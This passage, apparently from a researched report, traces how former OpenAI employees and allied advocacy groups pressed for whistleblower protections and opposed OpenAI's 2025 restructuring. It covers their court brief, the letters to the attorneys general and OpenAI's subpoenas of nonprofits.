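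AIWI credits the case of Kokotajlo and the Right to Warn signatories with influencing the bill. That is plausible, but it's hard to separate the letter's influence from that of the exit agreements and the complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, both of which Chuck Grassley had already raised with Altman in August 2024. In *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, his office gave AI companies' restrictive severance and secrecy agreements as the reason for the bill, which points more directly to the exit agreements than to the letter's four principles.

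The letter has had a clearer effect on how advocates argue for new laws. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) opened *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* with Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement and the letter's 13 signatories, then urged Congress to strengthen the current proposals. They also cited a case from January 2026, when OpenAI dismissed a safety executive a few weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said it had fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues did not claim to know who was right, but argued that an employee in her position can almost never prove retaliation.

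California has gone further than Congress. In September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI systems. It protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a danger the law covers, even if they turn out to be wrong. It also shifts the burden of proof towards the employer, which helps with the problem Sayidali and colleagues described. Employees can also ask a court to stop retaliation before a case is over.

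The evidence for the letter's influence on this law is better. Newsom had asked a group of experts for a report on AI policy, and their report referred to the signatories' demands. According to AIWI, SB 53 builds on the report's recommendations. But the letter was only one of several influences. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, also had whistleblower provisions, and Scott Wiener had introduced it in February 2024, four months before the letter. The experts knew about the letter, but they might have made the same recommendations without it.

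SB 53 may not last in its present form. In September 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) described a package of bills in the House of Representatives that would replace some state AI laws with federal rules. The office of Lori Trahan, who helped write the package, said it would "federalize" the laws on frontier AI safety in California, New York and Illinois. The part on catastrophic risk was still awaiting a committee hearing, and the final wording would determine whether California's whistleblower protections survived.

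## The court brief and the letter to the attorneys general in April 2025

Ten months after the Right to Warn letter, some of the people behind it acted together again. On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file an amicus brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. On 23 April, ten former employees were among the signatories of Not for Private Gain, a letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's restructuring. Five people signed both. The brief and the letter opposed OpenAI's proposal to take control of the business away from its charity, a narrower aim than the 2024 call for staff at every AI company to be free to raise concerns.

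They had a reason to act that spring. Goldman reported that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to receive all of a $40 billion investment led by SoftBank. The company first needed approval from both attorneys general, so even a delay could have cost it a lot of money.

### The brief in Musk's lawsuit

Musk accused Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI of breaking a promise to keep the organization a nonprofit. He had asked a federal judge in California, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to block the restructuring while the case went on. She refused in March but let other parts of the lawsuit continue. OpenAI and Microsoft wanted her to dismiss Musk's claims, and the twelve former employees wanted to support him in opposing the dismissal.

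Lawrence Lessig, who had been advising former OpenAI staff since May 2024, filed the request for the twelve. It isn't publicly known how much of the brief they wrote themselves, but one of them, Todor Markov, wrote a separate declaration.

According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, the former employees had worked at the company between 2018 and 2024, some as research or policy leads. They told the judge that the charity's control of the business had been a critical condition of their involvement. They said OpenAI had used it as a selling point, particularly with recruits who worried about safety, and that some people had turned down Google or Anthropic because of it. They argued that if the charity became a mere shareholder, OpenAI could no longer credibly promise to stop competing with a safer project and help it instead, because its new owners would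 want it to "race ahead to catch up". They wrote that if the charity agreed to such a change, it "would fundamentally violate its mission", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025).

The twelve were well placed to describe what OpenAI had told recruits. Their account is awkward for the company, which had said in a court filing that its structure made it harder to attract and keep skilled staff. Both claims could be true, because a structure that appealed to people worried about AGI in 2019 might put off an engineer comparing share offers in 2025.

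### Markov's declaration

Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, went further than the brief in a three-page declaration about the exit agreements and what Altman had told staff about them. Altman had claimed at a company-wide meeting not to know about the disputed clause, according to Futurism, and Vox then published documents Altman had signed.

This convinced Markov that Altman was "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees", Goldman reported. Markov concluded that Altman was probably lying about other important matters, including OpenAI's commitment to its Charter. He called the Charter a "smoke screen" that attracted and kept idealistic staff while doing nothing to restrain the company's growth. The restructuring plan had strengthened this belief.

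Altman's signature doesn't prove that he lied, since he may have approved the clause without reading it. Markov's second conclusion is even weaker, because a false statement about the exit agreements would not prove that Altman was insincere about the Charter. Markov also worked for a competitor, although his OpenAI equity gave him a financial reason to want Musk to lose. OpenAI did not comment directly on his allegations, which he made on his own behalf rather than for the twelve.

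### Eugene Volokh as local counsel

A second well-known legal scholar, Eugene Volokh, appeared for the twelve former employees. A commenter on the forum post *11 former OpenAI employees filed an amicus brief*, whose title undercounts them by one, noticed his name in the court records. Volokh is an expert on the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The commenter found his involvement interesting given OpenAI's secrecy agreements, but warned against reading too much into it.

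In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* (2025), Volokh wrote that he was "local counsel" on the brief and not otherwise involved in the case. Courts commonly require a lawyer from another state to work with one already admitted to practice there, and Lessig teaches in Massachusetts. Volokh's appearance on the brief is therefore not evidence that he was a continuing adviser to the group, as Lessig was.

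### Why the judge refused the brief

On 1 May, Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss*, refused to accept the brief. She explained briefly in a footnote that it "contains factual assertions" and did not help her understand the legal issues she had to decide.

Her reason makes sense at that stage of a lawsuit. When defendants ask a judge to dismiss a case, the judge generally assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Twelve people offering to confirm some of those claims could not help much with that question. Gonzalez Rogers had earlier accepted a brief from Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, when she was deciding whether to block the restructuring. That decision involved the facts and the public interest, which may explain why she treated the two briefs differently.

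The former employees' evidence was also a poor fit for Musk's case. He relied on emails from 2015 to 2019 to show what OpenAI's founders had promised him. The twelve could describe what the company told its staff from 2018 onward, but most of them had no obvious way of knowing what it had promised a donor several years earlier.

Musk did fairly well without the twelve. Gonzalez Rogers rejected his claim that the emails formed an express contract, but she let him argue that OpenAI's conduct had created an implied one. His fraud claim against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI also survived, as did his claim that they had breached a charitable trust. The trust claim was the closest to the twelve's argument. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reported that she sent the case to a jury in January 2026. Rosie Campbell, one of the twelve, could testify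 about the facts in person at the trial.

### The letter to the attorneys general

Obsolete, a newsletter about AI that obtained the letter before publication, named three main authors. Page Hedley, a lawyer, was the only one who had worked at OpenAI, in 2017 and 2018, and had recently left an AI policy job at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. Sunny Gandhi was Encode's political director, and Tyler Whitmer had founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The newsletter's writer had once consulted for Longview, which is a reason to be more cautious about his praise for the letter than about his account of who wrote it.

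The letter went to the attorneys general on 17 April, six days after Lessig filed the brief, and was published on 23 April. It has 25 pages and more than 90 notes, one of which cites the brief. A letter that long can hardly have been written in six days, so work on the two documents almost certainly overlapped. Lessig's involvement in both makes it more likely that the organizers knew of each other's plans, though it doesn't show that they planned the two documents together.

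The published list of signatories has 35 people and two organizations. Ten of the people had worked at OpenAI, including Hedley, whom Goldman left out of her count of nine. The others included law professors, including Lessig, and representatives of advocacy groups. Three were Nobel laureates: the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. Everyone in the group behind the brief was a former employee, but former employees were fewer than a third of the people who signed the letter.

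The signatories built their legal case on *Oberly v. Kirby*, the Delaware ruling on a charity's special duty to its own goals. They argued that a charity's directors may not do anything that clearly threatens its purpose, even if directors with no personal stake approve it. Such an act would be *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the organization's legal powers, and they thought that giving up control of the business at any price would qualify. They also argued that the charity could not make up for it with grants to health care, education and science, because donors had not given their money for those causes.

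The signatories spent much of the letter answering OpenAI's argument that it needed a conventional structure to keep up with its competitors. They said this assumed humanity would be better off if OpenAI built AGI first, which they doubted, citing reports of rushed safety tests, the exit agreements and the broken promise on computing power. In their view, the best reason to prefer OpenAI was its legal duty to the public, which the plan would remove. If the aim was to stay ahead of China, OpenAI could give its chips and staff to another American company or to the government. The Charter already provides for helping a competitor in some circumstances, but it is hard to imagine investors who had put in tens of billions of dollars accepting that.

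The signatories also pointed out that investors had complained about the cap on their profits, and that OpenAI had never explained why removing the cap required removing the charity's control. This was one of their best points, because it suggested a compromise in which OpenAI would remove the cap but the charity would keep control. The signatories did not want that compromise, since they also asked the attorneys general to preserve the cap.

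They had to guess at parts of the plan. They compared six existing safeguards with what they expected after the restructuring, and marked only two with a plain "No". These were the priority of the mission over profit and the directors' enforceable duty to pursue the mission. They called the end of the profit cap a rumor, and marked as unknown what would happen to the independent board majority and the promise to stop and assist. Several of their thirteen questions were meant to fill these gaps. They asked who would own AGI, whether the board had formally approved investments that depended on the restructuring, and what had changed since May 2023, when Altman praised the same safeguards to Congress.

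Not for Private Gain asked the attorneys general to strengthen the charity's board as well as stop the plan. It called for a board with its own staff and budget, prompt answers from management, and a majority of directors with no financial interest in the company. It also asked the attorneys general to remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the decision to restructure. These demands were sensible after the failed dismissal of Altman, though more staff and better information would not have stopped employees from threatening to leave for Microsoft.

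### Who signed which document

The table lists every former OpenAI employee who signed at least one of the three documents by name.

| Person | Left OpenAI | Right to Warn letter, June 2024 | Court brief, 11 April 2025 | Letter to attorneys general, 23 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Hilton | 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| William Saunders | 2024 | Yes | Yes | – |
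| Carroll Wainwright | 2024 | Yes | Yes | – |
| Steven Adler | 2024 | – | Yes | Yes |
| Gretchen Krueger | 2024 | – | Yes | Yes |
| Girish Sastry | 2024 | – | Yes | Yes |
| Daniel Ziegler | 2021 | Yes | – | – |
| Rosie Campbell | 2024 | – | Yes | – |
| Neil Chowdhury | 2024 or earlier | – | Yes | – |
| Todor Markov | By August 2024 | – | Yes | – |
| Richard Ngo | 2024 or earlier | – | Yes | – |
| Jeffrey Wu | By August 2024 | – | Yes | – |
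| Scott Aaronson | 2024 | – | – | Yes |
| Page Hedley | 2018 | – | – | Yes |
| Ryan Lowe | 2024 | – | – | Yes |
| Nisan Stiennon | 2020 | – | – | Yes |
| Anish Tondwalkar | 2024 | – | – | Yes |
| **Total: 18 people** | | **5** | **12** | **10** |

Only Hilton and Kokotajlo signed all three documents. Five people signed two, and the remaining eleven signed one. This suggests that the group had a small core and that others joined for a particular document. The brief added eight new signatories and the letter another five, so the group could still attract former colleagues almost a year after its first appeal.

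Four of the five former employees who signed the Right to Warn letter by name also signed the brief ten months later, although it dealt with a different subject. That is better evidence that the group had lasted than the overlap between the two 2025 documents. Five people signed both, but the documents came out twelve days apart and opposed the same plan, so someone who had signed one would have needed little persuading to sign the other.

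The overlap may be larger than the table shows, because six people from OpenAI signed the Right to Warn letter anonymously. Some of them could be among the thirteen who first gave their names in 2025.

Most of the signatories left OpenAI in 2024, but at least four of the 18 left earlier: Hedley, Stiennon, Ziegler and Hilton. Hilton was one of the two most consistent members of the group, and Hedley helped write the letter. Hedley told the Associated Press that he had watched OpenAI cut corners on safety testing in recent years, but he was outside the company by then, and people such as Adler and Krueger were in a better position to know.

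Some prominent former staff who criticized the plan signed none of the three documents. The Decoder reported that Miles Brundage had warned that the nonprofit was gradually losing control, and that Jan Leike had written of the restructuring, "Not what I signed up for".

### Two routes, one of them without Musk

The twelve could not easily separate themselves from Musk, whose side of the case they formally supported. Markov tried, writing on X that the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk and everything to do with the public interest". He may well have meant it, but a victory would still have helped Musk. Although Musk wanted any money he won to go to OpenAI's charity, according to Fortune's report on the 2026 trial, his competing AI company, xAI, stood to gain if OpenAI lost investment.

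Musk's other actions made it harder to see him as a disinterested defender of the charity. He had offered $97.4 billion for its assets, and Obsolete wrote that the bid was probably an attempt to raise the price of control or disrupt the restructuring. Meta, another OpenAI competitor, also supported his lawsuit.

Hedley told the Associated Press that some signatories of the letter were happy with Musk's lawsuit, but others were "understandably cynical" because Musk has his own AI company, xAI. Hinton said he was glad of "an effort to hold OpenAI to its mission that does not involve Elon Musk".

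The attorneys general also had powers that Musk lacked. He had to prove that OpenAI had broken a promise to him or a legal duty it owed him, and Gonzalez Rogers had already found that he had no right to sue on OpenAI's behalf. The attorneys general could act for the public directly and negotiate changes to the plan before the company carried it out. Both were Democrats and had political reasons to keep their distance from Musk, who had become deeply unpopular in their party. When Rob Bonta's office refused to let Musk sue in California's name, it noted that he seemed to have a personal and financial interest in OpenAI's assets.

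Five of the former employees both joined the brief and signed the letter, so the group can't be divided neatly into supporters and opponents of Musk. Of the five who signed only the letter, some may have objected to his lawsuit, while others may never have been invited to join the brief.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded to the brief by saying, "Our nonprofit isn't going anywhere, and our mission will remain the same." It said its commercial arm would become a public benefit corporation, like xAI and Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". It gave Goldman a similar reply to the letter, adding that the nonprofit would be "strengthened" and that OpenAI's competitors did not support a nonprofit. It also pointed to a commission it had set up to advise on its future charitable work.

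These replies did not address the main objection. The signatories accepted that the charity would survive and have plenty of money, but they wanted it to keep control of the company. The comparison with Anthropic was fair but limited. Not for Private Gain claimed only that OpenAI had committed itself to a higher standard and had benefited from doing so, not that an ordinary business could never build AGI responsibly.

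The remark about where former employees worked applied to Markov but not to the people behind the letter. After publication, the organizers told Goldman that none of the ten former OpenAI employees on the letter worked at Anthropic. They may have deliberately kept competitors' staff off the list, though nobody is known to have said so.

OpenAI made its case much more fully in the letter its lawyers sent to Bonta on 15 May. They were replying to a 9 April petition from a separate coalition of charities, foundations and labor groups, which was mainly concerned with the value of the charity's assets. OpenAI argued that it was competing with companies that had far more money and no charitable mission. xAI had raised more than $12 billion, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year, and Google had committed $75 billion. OpenAI said many investors had turned it down because it could not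 offer them ordinary shares, and those who did invest had insisted on changes to its structure. If it could not keep up, it warned, AGI might end up in the hands of a few people with no duty to the public. The lawyers also accused OpenAI's most powerful critics, especially Musk, of spreading a false story for commercial gain.

The figures are good evidence that OpenAI needed large investments. Luigi Zingales, a Chicago economist who signed the April letter, thought the existing structure was no obstacle to raising them, because investors could still earn 100 times their money. OpenAI had raised more than $46 billion since October, according to Obsolete, but investors could reportedly ask for most of it back if the restructuring did not go ahead. The fundraising is therefore poor evidence that they were content with the old terms.

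By 15 May, though, OpenAI had dropped its plan to remove the charity's control, which the former employees had opposed most. It now intended to offer investors ordinary shares and keep the charity in control. This supports the signatories' argument that what shares investors receive and who controls the company were separate questions, and it makes the original plan harder to justify.

The lawyers did not attack the former employees directly. They quoted the rejected brief's praise for the 2019 structure, including its claim that the structure was "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent". Two pages later, they complained that the same structure stopped OpenAI from offering its staff normal shares.

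### The May reversal and the later letters

On 5 May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, which was the main demand the former employees had published twelve days earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told employees the board had decided this after "hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general.

It is hard to say how much credit the former employees deserve. Altman did not mention them in that explanation. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had promised the previous autumn to review any restructuring, and Bonta's office had asked OpenAI for information in late 2024. The other coalition, with more than 50 California organizations, had petitioned Bonta two weeks before the letter was published. The former employees added expert arguments and publicity to a process that was already under way.

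On 12 May members of the group wrote to the attorneys general again about the new plan. Not for Private Gain said the change might be "a step in the right direction" but that OpenAI had given too few details to judge it, so it assessed the plan by assuming that Delaware's default rules would apply. According to The Star's *Group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring raises concerns about new revamp plan* (2025), the group thought the plan still did too little to keep OpenAI to its original mission. They argued, for example, that being a "large shareholder", as OpenAI had described the charity, would not give it total control.

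OpenAI's lawyers partly answered them in a letter to Bonta three days later. They wrote that only the charity would appoint the new corporation's directors, that it could dismiss them at any time for any reason, and that a sale or a change of mission would need its consent. They also admitted that many details were unsettled. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* described how a decision that many people first hailed as a win for public pressure came to look "hollower" as observers studied it.

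The next open letter, on 4 August, had many more signatories. Encode AI (2025) put the number at more than 100 people and organizations. Not for Private Gain organized it with The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, and EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California charities, foundations and labor groups. This letter was addressed to OpenAI rather than the attorneys general. Futurism's *Demand and Deliver* listed seven questions the signatories wanted answered, including whether the company would keep its legal duty to put humanity ahead of profit.

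| Letter in 2025 | Sent to | Signatories or authors | Former OpenAI employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April, published 23 April | Attorneys general | 35 people and two organizations | Ten |
| 12 May | Attorneys general | A smaller group, mainly law experts | One |
| 4 August | OpenAI | More than 100 people and organizations | Several, including Hilton |

Semafor's *OpenAI’s for-profit plan switch isn’t enough, opponents say* (2025) reported that the May letter came from law experts and one former OpenAI employee. That description fits Hedley, the only one of the April letter's three main authors who had worked there. The May letter was a technical update on Delaware company law, so the organizers may have seen no need to collect signatures again from the other nine former employees who had signed in April. Their absence does not necessarily mean that they had lost interest.

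In August, former employees became a small part of a broad campaign. Even if all 18 people in the earlier table had signed, they would have been less than a fifth of the signatories. Encode publicized the letter with the better-known names of Hinton, Lessig, the cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin and the actor Stephen Fry. Helen Toner also signed, less than two years after OpenAI's staff had demanded that she and the other directors resign. The letter was at least the fourth joint appeal Hilton had signed since June 2024.

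The attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead in October after securing commitments on safety and the charity's control. But the restructuring ended the profit caps that the April signatories had asked them to preserve.

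## The advocacy groups that supported the former staff

Only one of the three people who mainly wrote the April 2025 letter to the attorneys general had ever worked at OpenAI. The other two came from advocacy groups, and several more groups gave the alumni publicity, advice or political support. Most of these groups were small. Other organizations opposed or questioned the restructuring for their own reasons. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed organizations of both kinds because it suspected that Elon Musk might be behind them.

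### Encode and LASST, which helped write the 2025 letter

Encode campaigns for safe and responsible AI and calls itself youth-led. Its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) reports more than 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries and lists deepfakes, children's safety online and algorithmic weapons among the group's concerns. But *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) describes Encode as a three-person nonprofit. Sunny Gandhi, its political director, was one of the letter's main authors, and Nathan Calvin, its general counsel, also signed.

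Encode had already fought AI companies over legislation. It co-sponsored SB 1047, the California safety bill that Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders defended against OpenAI's complaints in August 2024. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, Encode worked on its successor, SB 53.

The letter's third main author, the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, founded and runs Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST). He had worked with Encode before the letter. On 27 December 2024, the day after OpenAI announced its restructuring plan, he signed Encode's amicus brief in Musk's lawsuit while at Raines Feldman Littrell, a Los Angeles law firm. Encode supported only the part of Musk's request that would have stopped the restructuring.

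That brief contains much of the legal case that ten former employees endorsed four months later. Whitmer relied on *Oberly v. Kirby* and asked how a company that had to seek a return for investors could keep the promise to stop and assist. He also quoted an October 2022 text message in which Sam Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety", a power the charity would have lost too.

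Encode also argued, as the letter later did, that the charity should not sell control over AGI at any price. It cited OpenAI's own warning to investors that it may be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". If OpenAI is right, the money the charity received for control could lose its value when AGI arrived.

Encode and Whitmer had therefore worked out much of the argument before any former employee publicly signed it. The former employees may have discussed it with them privately, but nothing published shows this. The former employees added their knowledge of the company, and officials and reporters had a reason to pay attention to them because they had helped build the technology.

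### Money from Omidyar and a job at Longview

Encode, one of the groups behind the letter, receives money from the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization set up by eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, and his wife Pam. Obsolete, which published the first detailed account of the letter, disclosed this because the network also funded its writer, who was a reporter in residence there when he published the letter. He did not say how much Encode received or who funds LASST.

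Page Hedley previously worked at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, and probably met people who fund AI policy work through that job. There is no public evidence that a donor commissioned the letter or influenced its contents.

In a formal statement in its December brief, Encode told the court that nobody except Encode and its lawyers had given money "intended to fund" the brief, and that no lawyer for Musk or OpenAI had written any of it. The funding assurance covers only money meant for the brief. Encode would not have to disclose a donor who paid its general running costs, even if the brief could not have been written without that support.

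### Groups that help whistleblowers

AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, connects employees of AI companies with lawyers who advise them for free. It also reviews the companies' policies on raising concerns. It found that OpenAI's promise not to retaliate might be voluntary rather than legally binding, and that the company had not ruled out using attorney-client privilege to keep an internal investigation secret. It also credited OpenAI with being the only major AI company that had published its full policy by January 2026.

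Kokotajlo and the computer scientist Stuart Russell both belong to AIWI's Publish Your Policies campaign. Kokotajlo's membership directly links the former staff to a group that supports insiders. It is also a reason for some caution about AIWI's account of the Right to Warn letter, in which he is the central figure, although AIWI relied largely on press reports and public posts.

Psst.org, which helps people inside technology companies raise concerns, also supported the alumni. Jennifer Gibson signed the April 2025 letter, Not for Private Gain, on its behalf. Arturo Béjar, who had led work on protecting users at Facebook, also signed the letter. The letter was mainly about charity and company law, so their signatures suggest that the organizers looked for support among people who had confronted other technology companies.

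The National Whistleblower Center endorsed Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act. This is poor evidence of a connection with the alumni, because an organization that promotes whistleblower laws would probably support such a bill anyway. The Center for AI Policy has a clearer connection, because it endorsed the bill and its representative Jason Green-Lowe also signed the April letter.

### The OpenAI Files

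In June 2025, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project released *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on how OpenAI went from a little-known nonprofit to a large commercial business. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder and only employee, told Field that the group had taken in less than $75,000 in the previous year. Sacha Haworth is executive director of the Tech Oversight Project, which had signed the April letter as an organization.

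The report drew partly on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees and other people close to the company, so former staff could contribute without signing anything. That would have suited people who were still bound by confidentiality agreements, or who hoped to sell their equity and did not want to annoy OpenAI, which ran the sales.

Confidential help is harder to assess than a signed statement. When Todor Markov accused Altman of lying, readers could consider that he worked for Anthropic and owned OpenAI equity. They can't weigh an unnamed source's interests in this way, so they have to trust the judgment of two organizations that were campaigning against the company. *The OpenAI Files* is also weak evidence of how many former employees were critical, because a few well-informed people could have supplied a great deal of material.

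Johnston's group then helped organize the August 2025 letter to OpenAI, which had more than 10,000 signatures by October.

### Groups with their own demands

The California nonprofits that petitioned Rob Bonta on 9 April 2025 were mainly concerned with the charity's money. They wanted OpenAI to compensate the charity properly for whatever it gave up, which a high enough price could in principle have done. The former employees and their allies asked Bonta to stop the transfer of control regardless of the price.

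The two positions were closer in practice, since the San Francisco Foundation, one of the California charities involved in the dispute, also asked for independent governance and oversight of the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer, said that those assets "are owned by the public". The foundation had questioned how much equity the nonprofit would receive and who would govern the new company.

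Obsolete was sympathetic to the April letter but raised one case where the money might be worth more than control. OpenAI is only one company, and if it slowed down for safety, others could overtake it. A truly independent charity with $150 billion could instead lobby for binding national and international rules on every AI company. This is a serious objection to the claim that no price could be enough for giving up control, particularly after the failed attempt to dismiss Altman.

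But the objection assumes a deal that OpenAI never offered. OpenAI planned for the charity's wealth to consist of OpenAI shares, which would also have given the charity a financial reason not to lobby for rules that might reduce the company's profits.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, appealed to the authorities about the charity's assets in September 2024, three months before OpenAI announced its plan. California nonprofits made their first appeal in January 2025. Both appeals came before the alumni's court brief and letter. The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity made a separate appeal in April 2025, asking officials to stop OpenAI from moving the charity's assets into a corporation. This was closer to what the former employees wanted than a demand for fair payment would have been.

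None of these organizations signed the April letter. The first good evidence of coordination comes from August, when the California coalition EyesOnOpenAI joined Not for Private Gain and the Midas Project in organizing the letter to OpenAI. By then, OpenAI had agreed that the charity would stay in control, but how much power and how large a stake it would really have were still in dispute, and both camps had an interest in the outcome.

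### What OpenAI asked the nonprofits for

A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony. In an American lawsuit, either side can send one to people who aren't part of the case. A recipient can object or ask a judge to cancel it, but usually needs a lawyer to do either.

OpenAI (2025) countersued Musk on 9 April 2025, accusing him of a campaign to damage the company. That August, a judge ruled that Musk had to face those claims, according to Malay Mail (2025). If Musk had secretly paid nonprofits to attack OpenAI, the payments could have been part of the alleged campaign.

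Calvin and Encode were among the first to receive subpoenas. In *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025), Calvin describes getting two in early August, one addressed to Encode and one to him personally. He was surprised when a sheriff's deputy knocked on his door during dinner.

On 19 August a process server tried to deliver legal papers to Johnston at home, but he was away. OpenAI's lawyers later emailed him two 15-page subpoenas, one for him and one for the Midas Project. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, received a subpoena in August, and the institute received another on 2 October.

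By 20 October at least seven nonprofits had said that OpenAI had subpoenaed them. Besides those in the table, they included the campaign group Ekō and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. OpenAI asked many of them about links to Musk, but it also sought much other information.

| Recipient | What else OpenAI asked for | What the recipient said |
|---|---|---|
| Encode and Nathan Calvin | Documents and messages about SB 53 or its "potential impact on OpenAI" | Calvin had none of the documents about Musk and Meta that OpenAI wanted |
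| The Midas Project and Tyler Johnston | Every funder, with dates and amounts, and documents on OpenAI's governance and structure | They had never spoken to Musk or taken his money |
| LASST | Documents and messages about SB 1047 and AB 501, a California bill that might have barred the restructuring | No public reply reported by Field |
| San Francisco Foundation | Everything connected with OpenAI's structure and governance | It had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk |
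| Future of Life Institute and Max Tegmark | Details not reported | The subpoenas were "quite broad" |

The account of Calvin's missing documents comes from the San Francisco Standard, as relayed by Gizmodo.

Besides his list of donors, Johnston's records included the confidential conversations with former employees behind *The OpenAI Files* and private information about people who had signed the August letter. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also wanted his organization's communications with journalists. If he had handed everything over, the company could have learned which former staff had been talking to one of its critics.

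### OpenAI's explanation

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended OpenAI's subpoenas in October after Calvin described his subpoena on X. Kwon wrote that OpenAI was defending itself against Musk, who was trying to damage the company for his own financial benefit. Encode had taken Musk's side early in the case by filing its brief, and OpenAI wanted to know whether it had a conflict of interest or links to competitors. Kwon added that OpenAI was not suing Encode or Calvin, and that using a sheriff's deputy to deliver a subpoena was normal.

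He later said OpenAI had subpoenaed the other nonprofits because they also appeared to oppose the restructuring and could in theory have had Musk's support.

Kwon's explanation is strongest for Encode. The group had chosen to enter the lawsuit, and its statement about who paid for the brief did not cover its general funding. OpenAI also had grounds for asking about Meta. It said in a court filing that Musk had tried to get Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to join his bid for the charity's assets (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk tried to court Mark Zuckerberg*). Zuckerberg did not join the bid, but Meta had separately asked California's attorney general to block the restructuring in December 2024.

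For the other groups, Kwon offered little evidence of Musk's support beyond their opposition to the plan Musk also opposed. That was weak evidence, since Public Citizen and many California charities had their own reasons to oppose it. OpenAI didn't apply this test consistently either. The Tech Oversight Project had signed the April letter and helped publish *The OpenAI Files*, but it had not reported a subpoena by late October. That doesn't fit a plan to subpoena every critic, whether the aim was to find funding from Musk or to frighten them.

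The questions about legislation are the hardest to justify. OpenAI could have argued that Musk might back tougher laws to hurt it, but it would have needed some sign that he was involved with these groups. Calvin wondered what the company could gain from learning how Encode had lobbied for SB 53 and whom it had spoken to. Field wrote that OpenAI had publicly fought the bill. Kwon denied that the company had opposed it and said OpenAI had only suggested how to align it with other standards.

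James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how Musk's possible funding of nonprofits was relevant to the lawsuit. He thought such broad demands might be appropriate between two giant companies but were oppressive when aimed at small nonprofits. He said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

Grimmelmann may have slightly overstated his point about relevance, because OpenAI had its own claims against Musk and a secret payment from him could have supported them. Even Johnston said he would not have minded being asked whether Musk funded him. OpenAI's request was a problem because it asked a small organization for all its donors and almost everything it had written about the company.

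### How the recipients responded

Johnston found a lawyer and talked with other nonprofits that had received subpoenas. Lawyers told him that the requests were unreasonable and that he did not have to produce everything, and as of October he had not. Encode found lawyers who would work for free, which Calvin said had saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The subpoenas probably led to more coordination among OpenAI's critics, because they gave groups with different aims a common problem.

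The dispute also hurt the Midas Project when Johnston tried to buy insurance against legal costs. Every insurer turned him down, and at least one explicitly cited the conflict between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he said. A watchdog without insurance has a strong reason to be careful about what it publishes, even if it never has to hand over a document.

Bell called the subpoena to the San Francisco Foundation a "fishing expedition" to find out what the foundation was planning. She also thought the argument over subpoenas distracted people from the restructuring. Haworth said OpenAI was making "paranoid accusations" about groups that mostly had nothing to do with it.

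The most surprising criticism came from Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on mission alignment. He had disagreed with the alumni before, calling the Right to Warn letter a serious mistake in 2024. Writing on X in a personal capacity, he said that "this doesn't seem great" and acknowledged that he might be risking his career by saying so. He warned that OpenAI could become a "frightening power instead of a virtuous one", and said he would not work there if it lacked a sincere commitment to doing good.

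The economist Samuel Hammond, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #15*, wanted OpenAI held to a higher standard than other companies because he expected it to soon have exclusive access to AI agents that could do extended legal work. A legal demand that a company can easily draft could then strain a small nonprofit's resources even more than it does now.

### What the judges decided

The publicly known rulings concern what OpenAI could demand from Musk and Meta in discovery, the stage at which each side collects evidence from the other and from outsiders. OpenAI had asked a judge to make Meta hand over documents about Musk's bid. Meta replied that OpenAI should get them from Musk and his company xAI. Musk's lawyers said they had already provided documents about the bid, and that OpenAI's "expansive discovery" was irrelevant to that phase of the case, Malay Mail reported.

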